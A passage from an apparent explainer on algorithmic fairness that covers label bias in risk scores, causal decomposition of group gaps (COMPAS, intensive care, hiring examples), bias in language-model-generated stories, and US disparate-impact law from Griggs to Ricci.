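Whether the original score was biased depends on the target quantity. Cost was a defensible choice because saving money was one of the programme's aims, and the record was accurate for a hospital that cared only about money. But the software's stated purpose was to find patients with complex health needs. Obermeyer and colleagues also cite evidence that such programmes do not reduce costs overall and work mainly by preventing medical crises. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias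 in data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of cost and health. The new version reduced the bias by more than four fifths on one measure.

### When more information makes predictions worse

An extra input normally improves predictions, or at least makes them no worse, but it can worsen predictions of the target quantity when a program learns from a biased record. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, show that this can happen even though the input improves the program's predictions of the record.

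The main example is the neighbourhood where a defendant lives. Suppose two people each have three past arrests. One lives where police make an arrest for 60% of crimes, and the other where they do so for 30%. The first has probably committed about 5 crimes and the second about 10. Suppose also that people in both areas commit 6 crimes on average, and that the number of crimes each person will commit in future is halfway between their past number and this average.

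| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 3 | 3 |
| Past crimes | 5 | 10 |
| Future crimes | 5.5 | 8 |
| Future arrests | 3.3 | 2.4 |

A program that uses only past arrests gives both people the same score. If it also uses the neighbourhood, it correctly predicts more arrests for the person in the heavily policed area, even though that person is less likely than the other to commit crimes.

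The general rule follows from a short calculation. Let w be the change in a person's score when the program gets the extra input. Among people with the same other features, these changes average zero. If both versions are the best possible predictors of the record, the average squared error in predicting the target quantity changes by:

E[w²] − 2 × E[w × Y*]

The first term always makes the predictions worse. The second improves them if the extra input tends to raise the scores of people with a higher Y*. If the input instead raises the scores of people with a lower Y*, or is unrelated to Y* among people with the same other features, the predictions get worse overall. Even an input with a weak link in the right direction can do harm if the improvement is too small to offset the first term. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that extra information does not hurt when the record differs from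 the target only by random noise unrelated to the features.

The same rule explains why leaving out the group helped in the policing example. At any given age, people in both groups were equally likely to reoffend, so adding the group changed their scores without any benefit.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tried this on records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county. One model used age and the number of past arrests, and the other added whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Since nobody knows who really reoffended, they simulated new crimes under a range of assumptions. The model without location predicted crime better when they assumed that people in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and arrest record. The model with location did better when they assumed these people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The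 choice of inputs therefore depends on an assumption that the test can't verify.

For health care, they could check the predictions against a measure of need. They used synthetic hospital data, which Obermeyer and colleagues had released in place of the real records to protect patients' privacy. One model predicted future costs from 150 inputs, including race, sex, age and past costs. The other used only the 128 inputs about current health. The smaller model selected more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year, whatever the number of places in the programme. It also selected more Black patients. Because it left out past costs and all the demographic inputs, the comparison doesn't show the effect of removing race alone. A hospital that has data on health would also do better to predict health directly.

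### Finding out whether a record is biased

An auditor needs information beyond the recorded outcomes to tell how far they depart from the quantity that matters. If 18% of one group and 9% of another are re-arrested, the two groups may reoffend at the same rate, with police arresting reoffenders in the first group twice as often. It may also be that 30% of the first group and 15% of the second reoffend, and police arrest 60% of reoffenders in both.

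One possibility is to compare the recorded outcome with a second measure of the same thing, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they compared costs with diagnoses and laboratory results. The second measure can also be flawed. A patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses, and Black patients in the study averaged 4.3 outpatient visits, compared with 4.9 for White patients. The number of chronic conditions may therefore understate how much sicker the Black patients were. The laboratory results, which rely less on a doctor's judgment, also indicated that Black patients were sicker.

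Surveys and direct observation can reveal crimes that the police miss. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a Seattle study in which Beckett and others used a survey and fieldwork to estimate the racial mix of people delivering drugs. Black people who delivered drugs were more likely to be arrested than white people who did, because police concentrated on particular areas. In another study they cite, Cai and others used mobile phone movements to measure how often drivers sped. The number of speeding tickets differed between neighbourhoods even after adjusting for how much speeding took place.

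If measuring the target quantity for everyone is too expensive, an auditor can measure it for a smaller sample. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest that a sample too small to train a model may still show which inputs improve predictions of the target. The auditor should choose the people at random, because checking only those whom officials already suspect would reintroduce the original bias.

An auditor can also learn from a change in recording practice. Suppose the police in the example moved their patrols so that they arrested 45% of reoffenders in both groups. The re-arrest rate would become 13.5% in each, and the outcome gap would fall from 9 points to zero even though reoffending had not changed. In a real city, new patrols might also deter crime, so the auditor would have to compare the affected districts with similar ones where policing stayed the same.

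When no outside measure exists, an auditor can still work out how biased the record would have to be to change the conclusion. If police never arrest people who have not reoffended, then for each group:

share who reoffend = re-arrest rate / share of reoffenders whom police arrest

In the corrected COMPAS file, the Black re-arrest rate was about 1.4 times the white rate. If the two groups had reoffended at the same rate, police would have to have been about 1.4 times as likely to arrest a Black reoffender as a white one. If police were only 1.2 times as likely, Black defendants would still have reoffended about 1.2 times as often as white defendants, a smaller difference than the recorded one.

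## Causal pathways: tracing each gap to its source

Even an accurate record shows only how large a gap is, not how it arose. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), which proposed equalized odds, showed that two very different causal processes can produce exactly the same data.

In the first story, an insurer knows each applicant's driving record and something that reveals their group, such as the language they speak at home. Good outcomes are more common in one group, so the most accurate score combines the driving record with a bonus for belonging to that group. In the second story, a lender knows each applicant's wealth. One group is wealthier on average, but repayment depends on wealth alone, so the most accurate score is the applicant's wealth.

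Hardt and colleagues chose numbers that make the two scenarios match. The insurer gives each applicant +1 or −1 for their group and adds a number for their driving record. Two applicants from different groups who both have a driving record of 0.5 score 1.5 and −0.5. These scores correspond to a 95% and a 27% chance of a good outcome. For the lender, 1.5 and −0.5 are two applicants' wealth on some scale, and their chances of repaying are again 95% and 27%.

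Only the insurer marks people down for their group. Yet the groups, outcomes and scores have the same joint distribution in both cases, so any test that uses only these gives the same result for both. For example, both scores violate equalized odds. The insurer could fix this by ignoring the group, while the lender would have to give a bonus to everyone in the poorer group. The features don't distinguish the two cases either, because the lender's "wealth" could be the sum of the insurer's two features.

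Hardt and colleagues therefore treat a violation of equalized odds as a reason to investigate, not as proof of unfairness. Plecko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, add that statistical measures cannot tell such mechanisms apart even with unlimited data, so an analyst has to make causal assumptions. *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (2026), a commentary on educational testing, similarly says that statistical criteria detect and describe disparities, while causal criteria help explain them.

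### Three routes from the attribute to the outcome

A study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s is the standard example. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) recounts that the university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The gap vanished within departments, and some departments accepted women slightly more often than men. Women had applied more often to departments with few places per applicant. Most people would object if the university had considered an applicant's sex, but many would accept a gap that came from applicants' choice of department.

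To separate such explanations, Plecko and Bareinboim use a template called the standard fairness model. Besides the protected attribute A and the outcome Y, it has two kinds of variable:

- mediators W, which the attribute may influence, such as education or choice of department
- confounders Z, which differ between the groups although the attribute does not cause them, such as age

Three routes connect the attribute A to the outcome Y. The direct route goes straight from A to Y, and the indirect route goes through the mediators. The third route goes through the confounders and is called spurious because A doesn't cause the difference that arises this way.

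The effect along each route comes from an imagined change to the members of group 0. First, give them group 1's treatment but leave their mediators alone. Next, also give them the mediators they would have had as members of group 1. Finally, replace them with the actual members of group 1, whose confounders are different. If Y(a, W(a′)) is the outcome a person would have with attribute a and the mediators that go with attribute a′, the three effects are:

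- direct = E[Y(1, W(0)) | A = 0] − E[Y | A = 0]
- indirect = E[Y(1, W(1)) | A = 0] − E[Y(1, W(0)) | A = 0]
- spurious = E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y(1, W(1)) | A = 0]

The middle terms cancel when we add the three lines, which leaves the outcome gap. (Plecko and Bareinboim measure the indirect and spurious effects in the opposite direction and subtract them, which comes to the same thing.)

Nobody can observe a person with one group's treatment and the other group's mediators. But if the model is right, and no unrecorded factor influences two of its variables at once, we can calculate the average from ordinary data:

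E[Y(a, W(a′)) | A = a″] = Σ P(Y = 1 | a, z, w) × P(w | a′, z) × P(z | a″)

The sum runs over every combination of z and w. The attribute appears in three places, one for each route. The value a governs outcomes for people with given features, a′ governs their mediators, and a″ governs their confounders. Each effect comes from switching one of these values from 0 to 1.

In the running example, suppose x is a mediator. If group 0 kept its 40% share with x but repaid at group 1's rates, 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 46% of its members would repay instead of 22%, so the direct effect is 24 points. Increasing the share with x to 60% then raises the repayment rate to 54%, so the indirect effect is 8 points.

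If x is a confounder, the same 8 points count as spurious. The bank's file would look the same whether members of group 0 have held their jobs for less time because employers avoid hiring them or just because they are younger.

### Why the best score keeps every route

As shown earlier, the best group-aware score has the same total gap as the recorded outcome. Plecko and Bareinboim prove that it also has the same direct, indirect and spurious effects. This is because the first factor in the long formula, P(Y = 1 | a, z, w), is the best score for a person with those features, so replacing the outcome with the score doesn't change the sum, whichever values of a, a′ and a″ we choose.

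The bank's group-aware score has a direct effect of 24 points and an indirect effect of 8, the same as for repayment. The blind score has no direct effect, because changing a person's group while keeping x the same doesn't change their score. Its indirect effect is 8 points, so its 24-point shortfall comes entirely from the missing direct effect. In other data, a blind score can include part of the direct effect through features that act as proxies for the group.

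The theorem applies only to the best possible score from all of A, Z and W. It also relies on the causal assumptions, though only for the outcome. The bank can see exactly how the score responds to a change in its inputs by entering new values, but knowing how repayment would respond requires assuming that nothing important is missing from the diagram. If that assumption is wrong, the score could depend on group membership when repayment doesn't.

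### A cutoff can change the route without changing the gap

A decision is the score plus the change made by rounding it, which is the margin complement. Each effect on the decision is therefore the effect on the score plus an effect on the margin complement. For the best group-aware score, this means that on every route:

effect on the decision = effect on the outcome + part added by the cutoff

Suppose a company's recruiters hired 10% of women without a doctorate. Being a man raised an applicant's chance of being hired by 10 percentage points, and having a doctorate raised it by 50. Half of the women and 70% of the men had doctorates, so the recruiters hired 35% of the women and 55% of the men. Of this 20-point gap, 10 points are the direct effect of being a man. The other 10 come through the doctorate, because the share who had one was 20 percentage points higher among men, and 20% of 50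 points is 10.

The company now trains a program on these records. The best scores for women are 0.1 without a doctorate and 0.6 with one, and the best scores for men are 0.2 without a doctorate and 0.7 with one.

| | Women hired | Men hired | Gap | Direct | Through the doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 35% | 55% | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Program, cutoff 0.65 | 0% | 70% | 70 | 50 | 20 |
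| Program, cutoff 0.5 | 50% | 70% | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Program, cutoff 0.15 | 50% | 100% | 50 | 50 | 0 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the program hires everyone with a doctorate and nobody else. The gap is still 20 points, but the cutoff removed the 10 points of direct effect and added 10 points to the route through the doctorate. Women with doctorates no longer do worse than men with doctorates, but applicants without one now have no chance. An auditor who compared only the total gaps would miss these changes.

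This is an improvement if the job requires advanced research, because the company has replaced favouritism with a relevant qualification. But if the doctorate matters little to the job and universities discouraged women from taking one, the company now gives more weight to that earlier unfairness.

The bank's choice of cutoff similarly changes the direct effect. With a cutoff of one half, the group-aware rule has a direct effect of 40 points and an indirect effect of 20. With a cutoff of one third, the bank lends to everyone with x in both groups, so the direct effect disappears and the indirect effect stays at 20.

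### Intensive care

Plecko and Bareinboim applied the method to records from an intensive care unit in Boston. They imagined doctors using a score to select the half of patients most likely to die in hospital or stay in the unit for more than ten days, then monitoring those patients most closely. Along the direct pathway, Black patients were less likely than similar White patients to have either outcome, and so less likely to be selected. Selecting patients by a cutoff made this difference larger.

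The paper also concludes that the indirect and spurious routes raised Black patients' chance of a place. This is doubtful, because both effects are negative, and under the paper's definitions a negative value means that the route favours White patients. The paper's analysis of census salaries follows these definitions, interpreting a negative indirect effect as favouring the higher-paid group.

A later study suggests another explanation for the direct effect, which looks like discrimination. In *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity*, Plecko, Secombe and colleagues (2025) studied deaths among 38,844 intensive care patients in Boston and more than a million in Australia. The table gives the majority group's death rate minus the minority group's (Black patients in Boston, Indigenous patients in Australia), in percentage points.

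| | Total gap | Spurious | Indirect | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | −0.4 | +1.8 | −2.7 | +0.5 |
| Boston | +0.8 | +1.1 | −1.3 | +1.0 |

The total gap in death rates has opposite signs in the two countries, but each causal pathway has the same sign in both. Minority patients were younger, by 13.6 years on average in Australia and 6.3 in Boston, which lowered their death rate. They also had worse chronic health and more emergency admissions, which raised it. After the researchers accounted for these differences, minority patients were slightly more likely to survive.

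That advantage appeared among patients admitted for medical reasons. Plecko and colleagues doubt that it is biological, because a biological advantage should also help surgical patients and because the two minority groups have very different ancestry. Missing data on poverty would not explain it either, because poverty makes survival less likely.

The researchers suspect that this apparently favourable direct effect comes from who reaches intensive care. Indigenous Australians were 2.8 times as likely as other Australians to enter intensive care for a medical reason, but 14% less likely to enter after planned surgery. If Indigenous Australians have less access to primary care, some will end up in intensive care with conditions that a doctor could have treated earlier. These patients are easier to save, so they lower the group's death rate. The researchers used the high admission rate as a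 sign of poor access and did not measure access directly, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. But it shows how a direct effect that seems to favour a group can result from worse treatment earlier.

### COMPAS, route by route

*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2023) gives figures for each causal pathway in the COMPAS data. It compares white defendants with all others, so the totals differ from the gaps between Black and white defendants given earlier. Positive numbers mean higher rates for non-white defendants, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

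| Route | Effect on re-arrest | Effect on COMPAS predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.1 ± 2.6 | 6.0 ± 3.0 |
| Indirect, through criminal record and charge | 5.1 ± 1.2 | 7.7 ± 1.5 |
| Spurious, through age and sex | 3.2 ± 1.5 | 3.8 ± 1.6 |
| Sum | 8.2 | 17.5 |

The gap in predictions is about twice the gap in re-arrests, and two thirds of the excess comes through the direct route from race to the prediction. Among defendants of the same age, sex, record and charge, race made no measurable difference to re-arrest but a 6-point difference to the prediction. In *Mind the Gap*, Plecko and Bareinboim found the same pattern, and that the cutoff contributed to the gap on every route. A small minority of defendants accounted for much of the direct effect.

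This is better evidence against COMPAS than the total gap, because it shows that differences in age and criminal record don't explain all of the excess. It still doesn't show that the software took race into account, because "direct" means only that the effect didn't go through the few variables in the diagram. Answers to the rest of the questionnaire could account for some of this effect, as with ProPublica's regression.

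### When a language model fills in the story

The theorem about the best score covers programs that learn to predict one outcome from one dataset. A chatbot learns from many sources, and it may also misrepresent how race relates to education or income. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Plecko, 2026) extends the method to such systems.

The study starts with real people from a national survey. In one version, a language model is given a person's race, sex and age and writes a short story that mentions their education, their income and whether they smoke marijuana every month. A second model extracts these details from the story. Plecko has the language model supply first the outcome, then the mediators as well, and finally everything, to see which of the model's assumptions change the effect along each causal pathway.

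Plecko tested ten openly available models on surveys about marijuana, diabetes and pay. Most of the real effects put minority respondents or women at a disadvantage. Depending on the model, 15% to 44% of these effects were larger in its output than in reality, and 7% to 44% were reversed. In the marijuana survey, minority respondents were 3.8 percentage points less likely to smoke marijuana monthly than white respondents of the same sex, age, education and income, but in the stories by Google's Gemma 3 27B they were 4.3 points more likely. An accurate score trained on the survey would have kept the true direction of this difference.

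### Which routes may a decision use?

Knowing the size of each effect doesn't tell a company which ones it may reproduce. For that, Plecko and Bareinboim use the weak and strong business necessity described earlier, named after a legal defence for practices that a business needs. A court or regulator would place each route in one of three classes:

- no necessity: the attribute must have no effect along the route on the score or on the margin complement
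- weak necessity: the effect on the score must equal the effect on the outcome, and the cutoff must add nothing
- strong necessity: the effect on the score must equal the effect on the outcome, and the cutoff may add or remove any amount

(The auditing procedure printed in the same paper uses a different test for strong necessity. It requires the effect on the score to equal the effect on the decision, which would forbid the change that the definition allows.)

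Suppose a regulator gives the doctorate strong necessity and gender none. The hiring program with a cutoff of 0.5 fails, even though it treats men and women with the same qualification identically, because its scores still differ by 10 points between them. Now suppose a second company gives everyone with a doctorate a score of 0.65 and everyone else 0.15. Its scores have no direct effect and carry the correct 10 points through the doctorate, so it passes. Yet the two companies hire exactly the same people. (Simply training a program without gender would not quite pass, because the doctorate would partly stand in for gender and carry 10.4 points.)

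One justification for treating these companies differently is that cutoffs change. If the first company had fewer jobs to offer and raised its cutoff to 0.65, it would hire only men, while the second company's score would still treat men and women alike. If the doctorate had only weak necessity, both companies would fail, since the cutoff adds 10 points to the gap along that route.

*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* uses a simpler version of this scheme, without the cutoff, to relate two criteria that usually conflict, demographic parity (which the paper calls statistical parity) and predictive parity (which it applies to scores as well as decisions). If no route is a necessity, every effect on the prediction must be zero, which leads towards demographic parity. If every route is a necessity, every effect on the prediction must match the corresponding effect on the outcome,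 which leads towards predictive parity. A regulator can choose something in between by treating only some routes as necessities.

In the paper's test on the COMPAS data, allowing more causal pathways brought predictions closer to predictive parity and made them more accurate, but widened the gap between the groups' predictions. Allowing or forbidding the pathway through age and sex made little difference.

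The scheme makes the choice clearer, but the two criteria still can't both hold when base rates differ. The far end of the range is also less strict than the paper suggests. If the effects on a score match those on the outcome along every route, the totals match too, which is base rate tracking. But a score can satisfy base rate tracking without being calibrated, as the example with six people showed. Predictive parity follows when the score is the best possible one, but matching effects alone don't guarantee it.

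### Who draws the diagram?

All of these results depend on a causal diagram that we can't fully check against data. Traag and Waltman (2022), in *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*, note that several diagrams usually fit the same observations. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, similarly criticizes methods that assume the diagram is known. Its full title includes a description of the underlying task as "a ridiculously hard social science problem".

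Even the causal role of a home address is open to dispute. Plecko and Bareinboim list postal codes among the confounders, which the protected attribute does not influence. But Traag and Waltman describe how people of some races were kept out of certain neighbourhoods. If that happened, race influenced where people live, and the address is a mediator. A regulator that allowed spurious effects but not indirect ones would reach opposite verdicts on the same lender, depending on which causal diagram it accepted.

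Unrecorded factors cause a second problem. In the doctorate example, suppose the recruiters ignored gender but favoured graduates of famous universities, more of whom were men. If the file doesn't record the university, the analysis will count this preference as a direct effect of gender. Rahmattalabi and Xiang (2022), in *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning*, point out that observational data can't rule out such factors, and that small errors in a diagram can greatly change conclusions about fairness.

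Controlling for more variables doesn't always help, because a control can hide earlier discrimination, as criminal records could in the New York bail study. In an example from Rahmattalabi and Xiang, a company's interviewers give women unfairly low marks, so controlling for those marks could hide the discrimination.

Rahmattalabi and Xiang recommend fixing a moment at which the decision-maker first perceives a person's gender or race, and holding constant only what happened before it. If the analyst starts at the final hiring decision, the file contains more of the relevant facts about each applicant, but the analysis misses any discrimination in the interviews. Starting earlier allows the analysis to include the interviews, but more of the relevant differences between applicants may be unrecorded. They accept that some data sets can't support a causal analysis at all.

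When an analyst can't rule out hidden factors, Plecko and Bareinboim suggest calculating a range for each effect instead of a single number. A wide range may not settle a dispute, but it shows how much a single number would have depended on the analyst's assumptions.

Even when everyone accepts a causal diagram, they must still decide which of its effects are unjustified. Traag and Waltman define a bias as an unjustified direct effect, and a disparity as an effect whose causal path includes a bias. In one of their examples, gender affects how much a scientist publishes, and publications affect promotion. If gender's effect on publications is unjustified, there is a gender disparity in promotion even though the promotion committee has no gender bias. They say that whether this effect is unjustified is an ethical question that cannot be answered with data.

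### Can race be a cause?

Some critics reject the approach on more fundamental grounds. To speak of the effect of sex on admissions, an analyst must imagine changing a person's sex while leaving other things alone. Causal diagrams assume that such isolated changes are possible. Under this assumption, called modularity, each arrow stands for a separate mechanism that could change without disturbing the rest.

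Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what it means to be a woman in a particular society, and they make a similar argument about race. In their view, the physical trait would not, without these supposed effects, have the social meaning that makes sex discrimination a special kind of wrong. The diagram of the Berkeley case instead treats sex as a trait that a person simply has, which then causes other things, such as applying to one department and not another. If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, there is no separate cause whose influence an analyst could divide into a direct part and a part that goes through the department.

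In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) adds that "discrimination" both describes an act and judges it. We therefore can't detect discrimination just by finding that race made a difference. We also need an account of the social practices that constitute racial categories, and a moral theory of how people in those categories should be treated.

One reply treats other people's perception of race, rather than race itself, as the cause. In one experiment, researchers sent employers résumés with randomly chosen names, and those with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks. The names changed employers' beliefs about applicants' race without changing anyone's race. Rahmattalabi and Xiang build their method on this idea. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, similarly argues that such experiments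 change a signal of race and not race itself, which is compatible with the view that race is a social construction. Weinberger accepts that deciding what counts as a signal of race is partly a social and moral question. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann have since challenged the appeal to perception in *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*.

In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) defend treating race itself as a cause by comparing it to colour. Suppose a bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson object. We can say that it pecked because the object was crimson or because it was red. Nobody can change an object from red to blue without also changing its shade, but redness is still a cause. Similarly, race may summarise many lower-level facts about a person and their place in society. Changing someone's race means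 changing some of those facts, so race and its components are not separate mechanisms and should not appear together in one causal diagram.

This answers the objection about modularity, but the analyst still has to say which facts make up a person's race or sex. In the Berkeley case, if the choice of department is part of what it is to be a woman, the gap it produces is part of the effect of sex. If the choice is a separate consequence of sex, the analyst can hold it constant, and the effect nearly disappears. Mossé and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method requires people to state such assumptions, so that others can challenge them on moral or factual grounds.

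The arithmetic holds whichever side is right. In the doctorate example, the recruiters hired men 10 points more often than women with the same qualification, and the cutoff of 0.5 removed that difference. Both statements describe the company's files and its program, and neither requires gender to be a cause. The critics object to the next step, in which an analyst says that gender caused 10 points of the gap and the doctorate caused the other 10, and a court or company treats only the first 10 as discrimination.

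## What disparate impact means in law

An American court can decide a discrimination case without settling whether race or gender is a cause. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a worker can win without proving that the employer considered race.

The doctrine grew out of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court considered a company that required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black workers more often than white ones, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held the requirements unlawful anyway. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991.

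### Three steps in court

Justice Department lawyers quote the current test in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion that is otherwise hostile to the doctrine. It has three steps:

1. The worker shows that the employer "uses a particular employment practice that causes a disparate impact".
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
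3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less disparate impact.

Suppose the running example described a job instead of a loan. Y = 1 means that a worker performs well, and x is a certificate. The employer hires everyone with the certificate and nobody else, so it hires 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0.

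The worker starts the case by showing the 20-point gap in decisions. The larger gap in outcomes, 32 points, doesn't defeat the claim at this step. The worker must also tie the decision gap to a particular practice. In *Wards Cove* (1989), the workers showed that a salmon company's cannery jobs went mostly to nonwhite workers and its better jobs mostly to white ones. The Supreme Court held that these figures were not enough, because many innocent causes could have produced them.

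The worker also has to choose whom to compare. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) gives the example of women among firefighters in Brooklyn. A court might compare them with the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City, depending on the facts of the case.

The link between the score and the outcome matters at the second step. In the example, 58% of people with the certificate perform well, compared with 18% of those without it, so the employer has good evidence that the certificate is related to the job. Federal guidelines call this criterion-related validity, meaning that data link a test to important parts of the work. The strength of this evidence depends on how accurately Y records performance. If Y came from supervisors who marked group 0 down unfairly, the certificate might partly predict their prejudice.

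(The versions of business necessity that Plecko and Bareinboim define apply to each causal route separately, while the legal defence applies to the whole practice.)

Suppose that, at the third step, the worker finds a practical test that would select 55% of group 1 and 45% of group 0, and that the people it selects would perform just as well. The decision gap would fall from 20 points to 10. If the new test cost no more, the employer would have little reason to refuse it. Raghavan and Kim write in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that workers rarely win this way.

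Still, a worker who showed that retraining a classifier would narrow its decision gap without making it less accurate would have a strong case.

### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal agencies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines, agencies compare each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate, and generally treat a ratio below four fifths as evidence of adverse impact. Raghavan and Kim give the example of an employer that selects 90% of white applicants and 67% of Black applicants. The ratio is 67/90, or about 0.74, which is below the threshold.

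The agencies meant the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb for deciding which employers deserved a closer look, and courts have generally refused to treat it as the legal test. A ratio below four fifths is sometimes enough to open a case, and a higher ratio doesn't rule out liability.

One reason is that the ratio doesn't account for chance. Raghavan and Kim compare two firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women, a ratio of 0.67. The first firm has 100 applicants of each sex and the second has 10. If the second firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have indicated a disadvantage to men instead.

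The larger firm's figures are better evidence, but still fairly weak. If the firm had been equally likely to hire men and women, a difference of 10 points or more would arise by chance about one time in ten. Courts that use the common 5% standard for statistical significance would not find the difference significant at either firm.

When there are many applicants, even a very small difference in selection rates can be statistically significant. With 100,000 applicants from each group, selection rates of 50% and 49.5% would differ significantly, although their ratio is 0.99. Software that screens applicants for many employers could easily reach such numbers. Courts therefore often consider both the size of a difference and how likely it is to have arisen by chance.

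The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is, as two more of Raghavan and Kim's examples show.

| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very selective employer | 2% | 1.5% | 0.5 points | 0.75 |
| Less selective employer | 90% | 73% | 17 points | 0.81 |

Only the first employer falls below the four-fifths threshold. But if each employer selected Black applicants at the same rate as white applicants, the first would hire 5 more out of every 1,000 Black applicants, and the second would hire 170 more. The second employer also rejects Black applicants at 2.7 times the rate of white applicants.

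### From rule of thumb to software metric

Watkins and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "disparate impact": a body of law, a finding by a court or regulator that someone has broken that law, and the ratio that programmers compute. They trace the ratio to a definition by Feldman and colleagues, under which a low ratio is itself disparate impact. The 1978 guidelines treat a low ratio only as evidence, and they concern employment, while programmers apply the ratio to any decision.

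The comparison group changed too. The guidelines compare each group with the group that has the highest selection rate, while the software definition compares each group with the majority. Suppose an employer selects 50% of the majority group, 60% of a second group and 45% of a third. The third group's ratio is 45/60, or 0.75, under the guidelines and 45/50, or 0.90, under the software definition.

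The guidelines compare selection rates, which are calculated from decisions. AIF360 also uses the label "disparate impact" for a ratio of base rates, but that ratio doesn't describe an employment practice unless the recorded outcome is itself an earlier decision, such as past hiring. Whether the ratio in a company's data is low or equal to 1 therefore doesn't determine whether its classifier is lawful.

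Raghavan and Kim also worry about models built to pass the test. Firms often measure the selection rates, remove the inputs that contribute most to a difference, and repeat until the model passes. The model may then be hard to challenge in court, even though nobody has found out why the difference arose.

An employer can also pass the test by choosing a convenient cutoff. In the job example, the employer could let every applicant through the first screening, for a ratio of exactly 1, and then interview people in order of their scores until the jobs ran out. Applicants with the certificate would still come first, but testing the screening wouldn't reveal this because the scores would affect who gets hired only afterwards.

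### When fixing one problem creates another

Title VII also forbids disparate treatment, which means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute. An employer that uses race to narrow a gap in its decisions may therefore avoid a disparate impact claim but face a disparate treatment claim.

The leading case is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The fire department in New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters a promotion test, and very few minority candidates scored high enough to be eligible. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court ruled that this was itself disparate treatment of the firefighters who had passed. To justify its decision, the city would have needed "a strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

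The rule is clearest for separate cutoffs, which Lipton and colleagues favour because they lose the least accuracy. Since 1991, Title VII has expressly forbidden employers to use different cutoffs on employment tests, or to adjust the scores, because of race or sex. The Constitution similarly restricts government agencies. If a court labelled white defendants high risk from a score of 6 and Black defendants from a score of 8, judges would apply "strict scrutiny", a demanding standard that the policy would probably fail.

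### Hellman's argument

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman accepts that separate cutoffs are probably unlawful, but in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) she argues that government agencies may sometimes use race inside an algorithm to decide how much weight to give other facts. Suppose unstable housing predicts reoffending for white defendants but not for Black defendants. An algorithm could count it only for white defendants, which would make the predictions more accurate for both groups.

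Hellman relies on two situations in which courts have allowed officials to use racial categories without strict scrutiny. The first is the census. In 2000 a federal court in Texas distinguished between collecting information about race and using it to treat people differently. Hellman infers that using a racial category counts as disparate treatment only if the category affects people fairly directly.

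The second is a police search based on a victim's description. When a victim says the attacker was a Black man, police may look for Black men, relying on a generalisation about witnesses, not about Black people. Hellman argues that the housing example is similar, because the algorithm relies on a generalisation about what unstable housing predicts for people of each race.

The comparison with the census is weaker than the one with the police search, because census figures affect people only through many later decisions, while a risk score may go straight to a judge. But the police search comparison covers only some group-aware scores. In the running example, having x adds 40 points to the score in group 1 and 30 points in group 0. Hellman's argument could justify that difference in weight. But people without x also score 30 in one group and 10 in the other, and this difference is a generalisation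 about the groups themselves. Much of the gain from adding race to a medical model may come from this kind of generalisation.

Hellman acknowledges that the Supreme Court has not ruled on either situation and that the case law may not follow any consistent principle. The argument also concerns the Constitution, not Title VII, which forbids employers from adjusting test scores by race. A court could decide that an employer who weighted test answers differently by race had adjusted the scores.

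Barocas and Selbst, and separately Kroll and colleagues, read *Ricci* more strictly, as forbidding an organisation to correct an algorithm after discovering its unequal effects. Hellman agrees with Pauline Kim that this reads too much into the case. New Haven took promotions away from particular people who had studied for the test, whereas a developer who changes a model before its next use takes nothing from any identifiable person.

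The Office of Legal Counsel goes further than those scholars and considers even a change that doesn't mention race to be intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. That could cover a developer who drops an input because it widens the decision gap, even if the finished model is blind to race. *Ricci* doesn't settle the dispute, because the Court ruled only on Title VII and left the constitutional question open.

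### American law in late 2026

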